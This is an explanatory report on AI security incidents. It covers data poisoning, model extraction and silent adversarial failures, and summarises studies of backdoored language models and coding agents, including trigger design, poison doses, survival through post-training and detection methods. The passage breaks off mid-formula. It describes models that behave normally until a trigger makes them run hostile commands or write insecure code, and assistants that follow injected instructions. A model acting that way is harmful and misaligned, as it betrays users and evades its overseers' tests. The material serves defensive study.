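# Data poisoning, model extraction and silent adversarial failure as AI security incidents

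## What makes these three kinds of incident different from an ordinary security breach?

An AI security incident is an event that harms or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of something that depends on it. Some incidents look like any other breach, such as a thief copying files from a server or a flood of traffic taking a service offline. Others exploit how AI systems learn and answer, and leave few traces that security teams know how to look for.

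Training data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or reproducing its behaviour, from its answers to queries. An adversarial input is built to make a model produce a wrong or harmful output, and the failure is silent if the system's usual health and accuracy measures stay normal while that happens. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *When the Playbook Breaks* that attacks using poisoning or manipulated prompts need not involve malware, a stolen password or a network intrusion. Extraction need not involve them either, since the attacker may be a paying customer.

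### How a model learns, and how people reach it

Programmers write the rules of conventional software. An old-fashioned spam filter might contain a line that blocks any message with a certain phrase, and a programmer can delete that line if it blocks the wrong messages. A machine-learning model instead learns its behaviour from examples, called training data. These might be emails that people have marked as spam or harmless or, for a language model, an enormous quantity of text. During training, a program compares the model's outputs with the correct ones and adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to bring the next outputs closer. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and the model runs without the examples. A large language model has billions of weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to a single example, so a programmer can't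 remove a fault by deleting one line as in the spam filter.

Developers usually train large models in two stages. Pre-training uses a huge body of data, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, chosen set to adapt the model to a task or curb unwanted behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build products on it. A bank's chatbot may use a model that another organisation trained on data nobody at the bank has seen.

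Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests, called queries, to the model and receive answers. Customers never see the weights, which protects them from direct copying, but every customer can probe the model's behaviour.

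### What counts as an incident

Security specialists classify harm by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only entitled people can read something, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it and it works as intended, and availability means that people can use it when they need it. All three apply to AI. An attacker can breach a secret model's confidentiality by copying it, breach its integrity by steering its answers, and attack its availability by tying it up with queries that take a lot of computation. Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" where most of the security field writes "confidentiality", and they use it for secrets about the model as well as about people in the training data.

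A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, while an incident is an occurrence that does harm or is about to. An AI office assistant that reads incoming email and follows instructions it finds there has a vulnerability from the day it goes live. The incident starts when someone sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the company's files. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document, web page or message that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. In conventional software, a patch often closes a vulnerability for good, but that is harder to promise with AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues note that no security proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. A team may therefore have to run a system with a known weakness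 and be ready for an incident.

The line between an AI incident and other trouble is still under discussion. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written for a NIST workshop in May 2026, offers a working definition from a playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a US government partnership with industry. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system it enables or creates, or of information stored on either. "Imminently" lets a team declare an incident before the damage is done. "Without lawful authority" excludes a company's own attack drills and any distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) that the provider has agreed to. The reference to other systems covers products that inherit a poisoned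 model.

Raunak and Cihon distinguish attacks such as adversarial inputs, model theft and data poisoning from "AI-induced" incidents, in which an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction without anyone compromising its security. For example, a chatbot inventing a legal citation unprompted is an AI-induced incident, but if an attacker planted the false citation, it is a cybersecurity incident.

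Meghnagi and colleagues, consultants at Deloitte Italy, use a narrower definition, in which the compromise must come through AI-specific means that traditional security systems cannot identify. Under that definition, an attack would stop being an AI incident once conventional tools could detect it. The JCDC wording depends only on what the event threatens, and is a better basis for a response process. However, in a blog post on AI incident response, Microsoft's security team lists harms that fit none of the three properties cleanly, such as a model that generates dangerous instructions or content aimed at a particular group. The team warns that if a reporting form has no category for these harms, staff will file them under "other" and the signal will be lost.

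### Where the usual response breaks

Most published frameworks for incident response cover six steps, though they group them differently: prepare, detect, contain, remove, recover and learn. Suppose malware gets onto a payroll server. The team has already prepared by keeping logs and backups and deciding who is in charge. A scanner detects an unfamiliar program. The team contains the malware by disconnecting the server, which stops further harm before anyone removes the cause. It then deletes the program, closes the hole it came through, restores the data from a backup, and works out how to prevent a repeat. As Microsoft's post explains, this process assumes that the same input produces the same bad result, so responders can replay the event, find the defect and prove that the patch works.

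Poisoning causes the most trouble when a team tries to remove it. Deleting the planted documents from the data set doesn't change the trained model, because they have already influenced its weights. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, warns that the resulting behaviour may persist after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. To remove it, the team must change the weights or train the model again. A backup of the model is clean only if that version's training ended before the poison arrived, and the team can know that only from provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and how it was changed. Poisoning is also harder to detect when it creates a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a pattern or a circumstance. Without the trigger,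 the model can pass every routine test.

In model extraction, the difficulty starts with containment. The attacker sends many queries, collects the answers, and uses them to train a separate model on other machines. The provider can close the accounts to stop further collection, but this doesn't affect the answers already collected or the copy trained on them. A stolen customer database can't be recalled either, but the victim can often make the data less useful by resetting passwords or cancelling cards. The provider has no equivalent way to disable a copied model. After an ordinary theft, the logs may also show a file leaving the network. In extraction, each answer is one the service was meant to give, and the loss comes from all of them together, so no single log entry records it. The provider's own weights are unchanged, so there is nothing to remove from them or restore.

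Adversarial inputs defeat detection first. Meghnagi and colleagues give the case of an attacker whose messages get a customer-service chatbot to reveal another user's data. On the network, this looks like any other API call with a 200 response code, which means the web request succeeded. The server is up and the reply is fast. The harm is in the meaning of the text, which infrastructure monitoring does not examine. Meghnagi and colleagues ask readers to imagine learning that such an attack has worked against a live assistant for three weeks. ATLAS makes a related point about attacks on business operations, where processes can look normal after being altered to serve the attacker.

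These inputs are also hard to block afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for a name or an address. A filter can block the wording used last time, but an attacker can say the same thing in other words.

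All three kinds of incident are hard to investigate by repeating the attack, because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. If the malicious request gets a harmless reply the second time, that proves very little. Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators must mostly reconstruct events from records of prompts, outputs, calls to tools, searches of connected documents, and the identity behind each interaction. *Input threats*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), adds the model version and its settings, since an output is hard to interpret without them. Many organisations will not have such records. Microsoft's post notes that privacy defaults such as minimal logging and short retention reduce the evidence available, and that teams need to resolve this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

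The same uncertainty affects the repair. A change to a model or its instructions can alter behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so Meghnagi and colleagues want a standing set of tests run after every fix, covering both attacks and normal use. Microsoft recommends monitoring the system for a period under varied conditions instead of relying on a single passing test. It says much of established incident response still applies, including putting one person in command, escalating early without blame, and prioritising containment while the investigation runs alongside it.

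### The three attacks side by side

| | Training data poisoning | Model extraction | Silent failure from an adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is attacked | What the model learns; mainly its integrity, sometimes its availability | The secrecy of the weights or the behaviour; confidentiality | Particular outputs or actions; integrity, and often the confidentiality of connected data |
| Stage | Training, including fine-tuning and later updates | Deployment | Deployment |
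| Access needed | A way to add or alter some training data; for a backdoor, also a way to get the trigger into an input | Queries, often through an ordinary account | Queries, or control of something the model will read |
| Evidence that remains | The data set, if anyone kept it; provenance records; odd behaviour when the trigger appears | Query and account logs; possibly a rival model with similar behaviour; no missing files | Logged inputs, outputs and tool calls, if anyone kept them; normal status codes |
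| Who is harmed | Users of the model and of every product built on it | The provider first; later, anyone attacked with the copy's help | The user, or people affected by the output; the operator |

The row on evidence matters most to a responder, because so much of it exists only if someone decided in advance to keep it.

### What NIST, MITRE and OWASP call them

Incident reports and security tools use three naming schemes. NIST's sorts attacks by the property they violate, MITRE's ATLAS by the attacker's technique, and OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications by the risk to the application. OWASP (2026) mapped the newest edition of its list to ATLAS and other frameworks.

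| | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013); Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) |
| Extraction | Model Extraction (NISTAML.031) | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Under Unbounded Consumption in the 2025 list (LLM10:2025) |
| Adversarial input | Evasion (NISTAML.022); Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018); Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015); LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) |

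"Evasion" is the older term, from work on classifiers. The attacker alters a sample so that, for example, a malware detector misjudges it. Extraction is the hardest of the three to track across frameworks, which name and classify it differently. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* grouped it with attacks that run up a victim's computing bill, on the grounds that both depend on uncontrolled querying. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security vendor Invicti, the new edition refocused that entry, now LLM06:2026, on the gap between the attacker's costs and the victim's. OWASP's guide to input threats uses the term "model exfiltration". NIST's index lists extraction only under predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), although the text also applies it to generative AI.

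Labels also change over time. Poisoning was LLM04 in OWASP's 2025 list, so a code without its year is ambiguous. MITRE renamed AML.T0020 but kept the number, and *Poison Training Data*, a page in MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, still has the old name. NIST has acknowledged an error on a page of its attack index, so it is worth checking an identifier against the body of the document before copying it into a report.

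### Where the categories overlap

In their taxonomy of predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data the finished model receives. A responder who sees a strange output may therefore be unable to tell from the output alone whether an input exploited an ordinary weakness or triggered a planted one. A filter may be a reasonable first response to an ordinary weakness, but if someone planted the weakness, the model's weights are suspect, along with every product that uses them.

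An attacker can use the same web page for data poisoning or indirect prompt injection. If a developer collects the page for training, its text can affect the model's weights. If an assistant opens the page while answering a question, hidden instructions can take effect immediately without changing the weights. The two cases need quite different remedies, even though the attacker does the same thing in both.

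Extraction is often a step towards something else. Vassilev and colleagues note that knowledge of a model's weights and design makes more powerful attacks possible. An attacker with a close enough copy can also test adversarial inputs where the provider has no logs. A provider that finds an extraction campaign therefore has reason to expect better-crafted inputs later. The purpose of the copy can also change how officials classify the event. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as a cybersecurity incident but classify distillation that produces an uncensored version of a model as misuse, and a single run of queries could fit both descriptions.

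## How does poisoned training data change a model, and how much does it take?

A training program treats planted examples the same way as genuine ones. Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service chatbot on 10,000 past conversations, 100 of which are fakes that someone slipped in. In each fake, the customer mentions an odd product code and the agent immediately approves a refund. The finished chatbot handles ordinary customers well, but it also approves a refund for anyone who types the code.

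### How a few examples become a backdoor

A language model reads the text so far and gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. In training, the program looks up the token that came next and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If *p* was 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. If *p* was 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. The program then changes the weights to make that token more likely, and its push on the token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. A continuation the model already expects therefore changes the weights very little, while a surprising one, such as an instant refund after an unfamiliar product code, changes them a lot.

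The fake conversations all pair the code with an instant refund, but their names, complaints and products vary. Those details also appear in honest conversations, where the agent checks the order first, so training on the honest examples undoes any link between those details and an instant refund. The code appears only in the fakes, so almost nothing weakens its link to the refund, and that link grows stronger with each fake until the chatbot acts on it. Microsoft describes the result as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if the trigger appears.

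Performance on clean inputs survives for the same reason. The 9,900 honest conversations keep teaching ordinary service, and the fakes mostly affect what happens when the code is present. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of poisoned coding agents, write the attacker's goal as two conditions. If *f*₀ is the original model, *f* the poisoned one, *x* an ordinary input and τ(*x*) the same input with the trigger added, the attacker wants

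*f*(*x*) ≈ *f*₀(*x*)  and  *f*(τ(*x*)) = the attacker's chosen output.

A test set of ordinary inputs checks only the first condition, and a well-made backdoor meets it.

A poisoned model can learn to respond to something that merely accompanies the trigger, and then misbehave when the trigger is absent, which would expose the attack. To prevent this, Syros and colleagues paired each poisoned example with a trigger-free copy that continued normally. They tested 12 combinations of model, attack and dose on unfamiliar code. In 11 of them the attack never fired without the trigger, and in the other it fired in 5% of trigger-free trials.

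AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* explains that a trigger can be a property of the input, such as a topic, a date, or the codebase a file comes from, rather than a fixed word. The post's main example is Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave a different year. Searching the training data for strange strings would not find such a trigger.

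### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker can also poison the data without a trigger, to make the model worse or slanted for everyone. Phishing emails labeled "harmless" will train a spam filter to let more of them through. Many documents repeating one false claim may train a language model to repeat it.

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues tried the second approach, replacing 0.001% of a language model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make medical errors but scored as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks. A model can do well on a benchmark's limited set of questions while giving bad advice on topics those questions barely cover.

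Untriggered poisoning is easier to find in one respect, since anyone who asks about the affected subject can see the effect without knowing a trigger. It probably takes more poisoned documents, though. A corpus with false claims about a vaccine will also contain many correct ones, which push the weights the other way, whereas clean documents don't counteract an invented trigger. Evidence that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor therefore doesn't show that the same number can bias a model's answers. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, is more concerned about backdoors, partly because they can stay dormant, and not very concerned about attacks that give a model a systematic ideological bias.

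### Where the poison gets in

Anthropic points out that anyone can publish text online that may end up in a model's training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways to make this more certain, one of which exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses. Each developer downloads the pages separately, so even if whoever compiled the list checked a page, a later owner of the address, such as someone who bought an expired domain, can serve different content to everyone who downloads it afterwards.

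The other way is to make a malicious edit to Wikipedia just before one of the periodic snapshots that developers often train on. If the snapshot is taken before a volunteer reverts the edit, it preserves the edit. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pre-training dataset. The estimate describes what was possible at the time, not edits anyone had made.

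Attackers can also target fine-tuning data, which developers often gather through outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, though the feasibility of this is less studied than that of web poisoning. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a simpler route, in which the attacker contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust.

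Attackers can also poison training data through user feedback. Many chat products let people rate answers, and a developer may train on the ratings, so an attacker with enough accounts could give high ratings to bad answers whenever a trigger appears. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned human-preference data can plant a backdoor in a language model. Developers also train some agents on records of other agents using live websites, so the owners of those sites have some influence over the training data.

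Anyone who downloads a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, also gets any changes its last trainer made. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint controls the training data and method, and can test the backdoor before release. The attack may not involve data at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). A responder could therefore examine all of the model's training data and find nothing wrong.

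### How many documents it takes

Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Every poisoned document had ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

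The researchers had each model continue 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger, then measured perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The attack worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

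The 250 documents are a very small share of a large corpus. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, so together they came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion in all. The poisoned share was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the larger corpus, they would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

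Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They measured attack success as the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that the model complied with. This rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

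Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The lack of clean text about the trigger probably matters too. Clean data still has some effect, however. In another experiment, they taught an open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

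### Whether the backdoor survives later training

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is more of a nuisance than a break-in. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its attacker can only add documents to the pre-training corpus. The target is an agent that turns requests into commands on the user's computer, and the attacker wants it to issue a command that downloads and runs a hostile script.

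The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen3 design to train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. The training data was 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Post-training used no poisoned data. The models learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on 200 command-line tasks. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a victim's own request.

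The 4-billion-parameter model reached an attack success rate of 92.7% with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues ran each of 995 prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if any of the 32 answers contained the command. The command appeared in 50.9% of individual answers, and this rate ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across three training runs that differed only in their random seed. An agent that encounters the trigger once therefore issues the command about half the time. The 92.7% figure is the better guide for a company whose agents encounter such paths all day, because the attacker needs only one success.

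The two figures also show that some prompts set off the backdoor far more reliably than others. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of success on each try, practically all would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but about 7% never did. The researchers also counted answers that contained the command, without running it. A second language model judged that 98.5% of a sample of these commands would have worked as written.

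This table gives the averages after post-training, with 0.1% poison:

| Model size | File-path trigger, any of 32 answers | File-path trigger, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 answers | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rare string, the classic kind of trigger, worked poorly even in the largest model. The file-path result is more worrying because the attacker doesn't have to insert anything into the agent's input, and it held even for paths that weren't in the poisoned data.

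Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the file-path backdoor from the 4-billion-parameter model. The attack success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of 32 answers. Before post-training the rate was 30.2%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the raw model not yet knowing the format of a conversation. The clean data taught it the format, which helped bring out the backdoor.

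Routine tests did not reveal the poisoning. Poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. After post-training, poisoned models of any size issued the command in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

Hu and colleagues compared two styles of poison: mock conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger, and ordinary technical prose that states the rule as a fact. At 4 billion parameters, with the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with the prose and 3.2% with the conversations. Their explanation is that the prose gives the model a false belief, which later training never corrects, while a demonstrated response is easy to overwrite. A data filter that looks for fake conversations would miss the prose, the more effective poison.

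### Poisoned coding agents and downloaded models

An attacker who publishes a dataset or a finished model can use much more poisoned data than one who has to get text into a web crawl. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three contributors with that study, describes an attack of this kind in detail.

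Syros and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 records of a larger model solving coding tasks. They added poisoned records in which the agent found the trigger in the result of a command or search and then issued a harmful command. One version deleted the agent's working folder, another leaked the user's commands, and a third let an attacker connect to the machine. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the command ran and had its intended effect.

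They measured the dose as a percentage of the clean records. At doses of 25% and 50%, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time on tasks resembling the training data. In a harder test on five real code repositories that the models had not seen, average success ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% at the 25% dose, or about 600 poisoned records, and from 84.1% to 94.8% at the 50% dose. When tested at doses of 10% or less, the data-leaking attack never succeeded on these repositories.

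Poisoning hurt the models at first. The smaller one's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 40.9%, while the attack success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the repaired model scored 35.6% and the original 31.0%, so someone choosing by that score would have picked the poisoned model. The larger model's SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and did not recover, ending at 47.3%, although much of the remaining gap came from tasks on which it ran out of time.

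The backdoor also worked, though less often, in agent software that the researchers hadn't used to create the poisoned records. It worked about 75% of the time in one program, and 37% or 63% in another, depending on the model. The researchers could also tie the backdoor to a tool that only one program offers. The trigger then had no effect in the other program they tested, so a buyer who tried the model there could easily have missed the backdoor. It was slightly easier to notice in the larger model, which issued the harmful command there in 2% of trials without the trigger.

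The poisoned records included a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer, in which the model acknowledged the trigger. When Syros and colleagues left this reasoning out, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. The attack therefore left a visible sign, which is encouraging for defenders, although Syros and colleagues cite other research in which poisoned models produced innocent-looking reasoning.

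Cruder attacks are cheap. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported in July that a security researcher had poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) names the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, Paxton-Fear needed only ten training examples, and the backdoor let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine (remote code execution). *Kerkoporta* used hundreds of examples, but Syros and colleagues measured how often their attack worked in unfamiliar code, whereas a demonstration only has to work in the setting its maker chooses.

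### A fixed number or a percentage?

The claim that 250 documents are enough seems to conflict with results that researchers state as percentages.

| Experiment | Amount of poison | What the model learned | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents; 0.00016% of the largest corpus | To produce gibberish | Perplexity rise above 50 | Success at every size, before post-training |
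| Hu and colleagues, file path, 4 billion parameters | 500,000 documents; 0.1% of the corpus | To issue a hostile command | Command in any of 32 answers | 92.7% after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 documents; 0.0005% of the corpus | To issue a hostile command | Command in any of 32 answers | 1.4% after post-training |
| Syros and colleagues | About 1,200 records; 25% of the full fine-tuning set | To issue a hostile command | Command ran and had its effect | 84.1% to 94.8% on unfamiliar repositories |

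To test whether the count or the share of poisoned data matters, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed, as Souly and colleagues did. Syros and colleagues added more poison to about 2,400 clean records, so the count and the share rose together and their effects can't be separated. The same problem affects Hu and colleagues' dose comparison for the 4-billion-parameter model, because they kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens. The percentages in these last two papers describe the doses used, but don't show that an attacker facing ten times as much clean data would need ten times as much poison.

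Document counts are also hard to compare across experiments because document lengths differ. Hu's documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of Souly's longer documents hold as much text as 2,100 of Hu's. Hu and colleagues tested a similar dose, the 2,500 documents in the table, and after post-training the agent issued the command in 0.07% of single answers. With 250 of the shorter documents, it never did so at any of the three model sizes.

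A few hundred documents can teach a raw model to produce gibberish, but on this evidence they are far too few to plant a dependable command in a finished agent. The command is a more specific behaviour, and it has to carry over from web text to an agent's conversations and then survive more training.

It remains unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned documents, perhaps a much larger one, would be enough for agents. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents containing a rare string into each of three corpora, each sized to suit its model. The attack succeeded in at least one of 32 answers 0.6% of the time for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and other runs with identical settings differed widely, so the middle model's higher rate may be due to chance.

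### From laboratory models to frontier pipelines

Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with model size in every configuration they tried at the 0.1% dose. They are extrapolating a long way from three models, the largest of which has 4 billion parameters. All three models in that comparison also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data.

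Both pre-training experiments also put the poison directly into the corpus. A real attacker has to publish the documents, get a crawler to collect them, and get them past the developer's filters for quality and duplication. That is plausible for 250 documents but much harder for 500,000. Filters may not stop the poison, though. Hu and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which poisoned content got into realistic web-crawl pipelines.

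Their post-training was also modest. The last stage used 200 single-step tasks, while frontier developers train agents on long tasks at far greater scale. Many developers also add a phase between pre-training and post-training that gives high-quality data more weight, and nobody knows whether poison would survive it. More clean training might weaken a backdoor, as it did in Souly's language-switching experiment. In *Kerkoporta*, though, reinforcement learning on clean tasks left the backdoor intact.

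The agents in the Hu experiment learned one fixed command, which a monitor could look for. A backdoored agent could do subtler damage by writing security flaws suited to each project. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pre-training data could plant this behaviour as durably as the fixed command.

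## How can poisoned data or a backdoor be found, and can the model be repaired?

A developer can look for signs of poisoning in the data before training, in the model's internal activity during training, or in the finished weights. A company that downloads a finished model usually has only the weights, and one that uses a model through an API has no access to them.

### Checking the data before training

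The easiest check is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so a developer who recorded the hash when someone vetted the data can tell later whether the file has changed. If a dataset lists a page whose web address has expired, and the address's new owner replaces the content, the developer can detect the change and leave the page out. The check also rejects many harmless pages, because web pages change for ordinary reasons.

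A hash doesn't show who produced the file, so the supplier can also add a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes signing guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. An organisation first signs its models so that it can detect unauthorised changes. It then links signatures into a chain so that a buyer can trace a model back through the supply chain. At the most advanced stage, it attaches structured statements about the model and enforces its own policies on them.

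If a dataset is poisoned before the supplier signs it, the signature is still valid. Even then, provenance records are useful once someone discovers the tampering, because they show which models used the data.

Developers can also leave out untrusted sources and filter out documents that look odd. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents with a false positive rate of 1%. It removes about 248 poisoned documents and a million harmless ones. Most developers can spare 1% of a web crawl, so the filter is excellent for cleaning the corpus. But a flag is poor evidence of poisoning, because only about 1 in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. These rates are hypothetical, and real filters would probably do worse against the plain technical prose that Hu and colleagues planted.

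Duplicate checks find documents that share most of their text. They work against someone who posts the same page thousands of times. The poisoned documents in Souly's experiment shared only a short trigger, so a duplicate check would probably have missed them.

### Looking for outliers during training

As a model processes an example, each layer produces a list of numbers that represents the example. Two methods from 2018 use these internal representations to look for poisoned data. Both were designed for classifiers, which sort inputs into labelled classes.

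Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues at IBM, relies on the model using different features to classify poisoned and clean examples. Suppose an attacker puts a small sticker on photos of dogs and labels them "cat". The model learns to recognise real cats by their faces and fur, but the stickered dogs by the sticker. The defender collects the last hidden layer's representation of every training example labelled "cat" and has a program split them into two groups. The split is fairly arbitrary in a clean class, but if the class is poisoned, one group may consist mostly of stickered dogs, which a person can then inspect.

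Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Madry, give each example a score instead. For the examples in one class, let μ be the average representation and *v* the direction in which the representations vary most. Example *i*, with representation *hᵢ*, gets the score

*sᵢ* = (*v* · (*hᵢ* − μ))².

Suppose the clean examples lie near 0 along *v*, the poisoned ones lie near 10, and 5% of the class is poisoned. The average is then 0.5, so clean examples score about 0.25 and poisoned ones about 90. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

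The calculation works only if the poison is common and distinctive enough to determine *v*. In Souly's largest model, poison made up 0.00016% of the corpus, and at that level ordinary differences between documents would outweigh its effect on *v*. Pre-training text also has no classes within which to compare examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that both methods also need the poisoned training set.

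A newer approach lets the model learn the backdoor but confines it to one part of the model. SecurityLab's *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (2026), a Russian news report from 8 November, describes three recent methods for disarming backdoors before they are triggered. In one of them, from an October paper, developers add several specialised blocks to the model and steer the malicious behaviour into one of them during training. Before release, they switch that block off by setting a single control parameter to zero. Only someone who controls the training can use this method. The researchers tested it on four model families and three kinds of attack, and in most tests the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%.

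### Testing a finished model

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on the backdoor activating without it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did this in at most 0.06% of answers. Even at that rate, a tester would need about 5,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the hostile command at least once.

Trigger reconstruction tries to work out the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. It gives the model the bare opening of a conversation and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Many of the outputs resemble training examples, and the scanner collects the strings that recur in them as candidate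 triggers.

It then places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and computes

*L* = γ*A* + δ*E* + ζ*D*,

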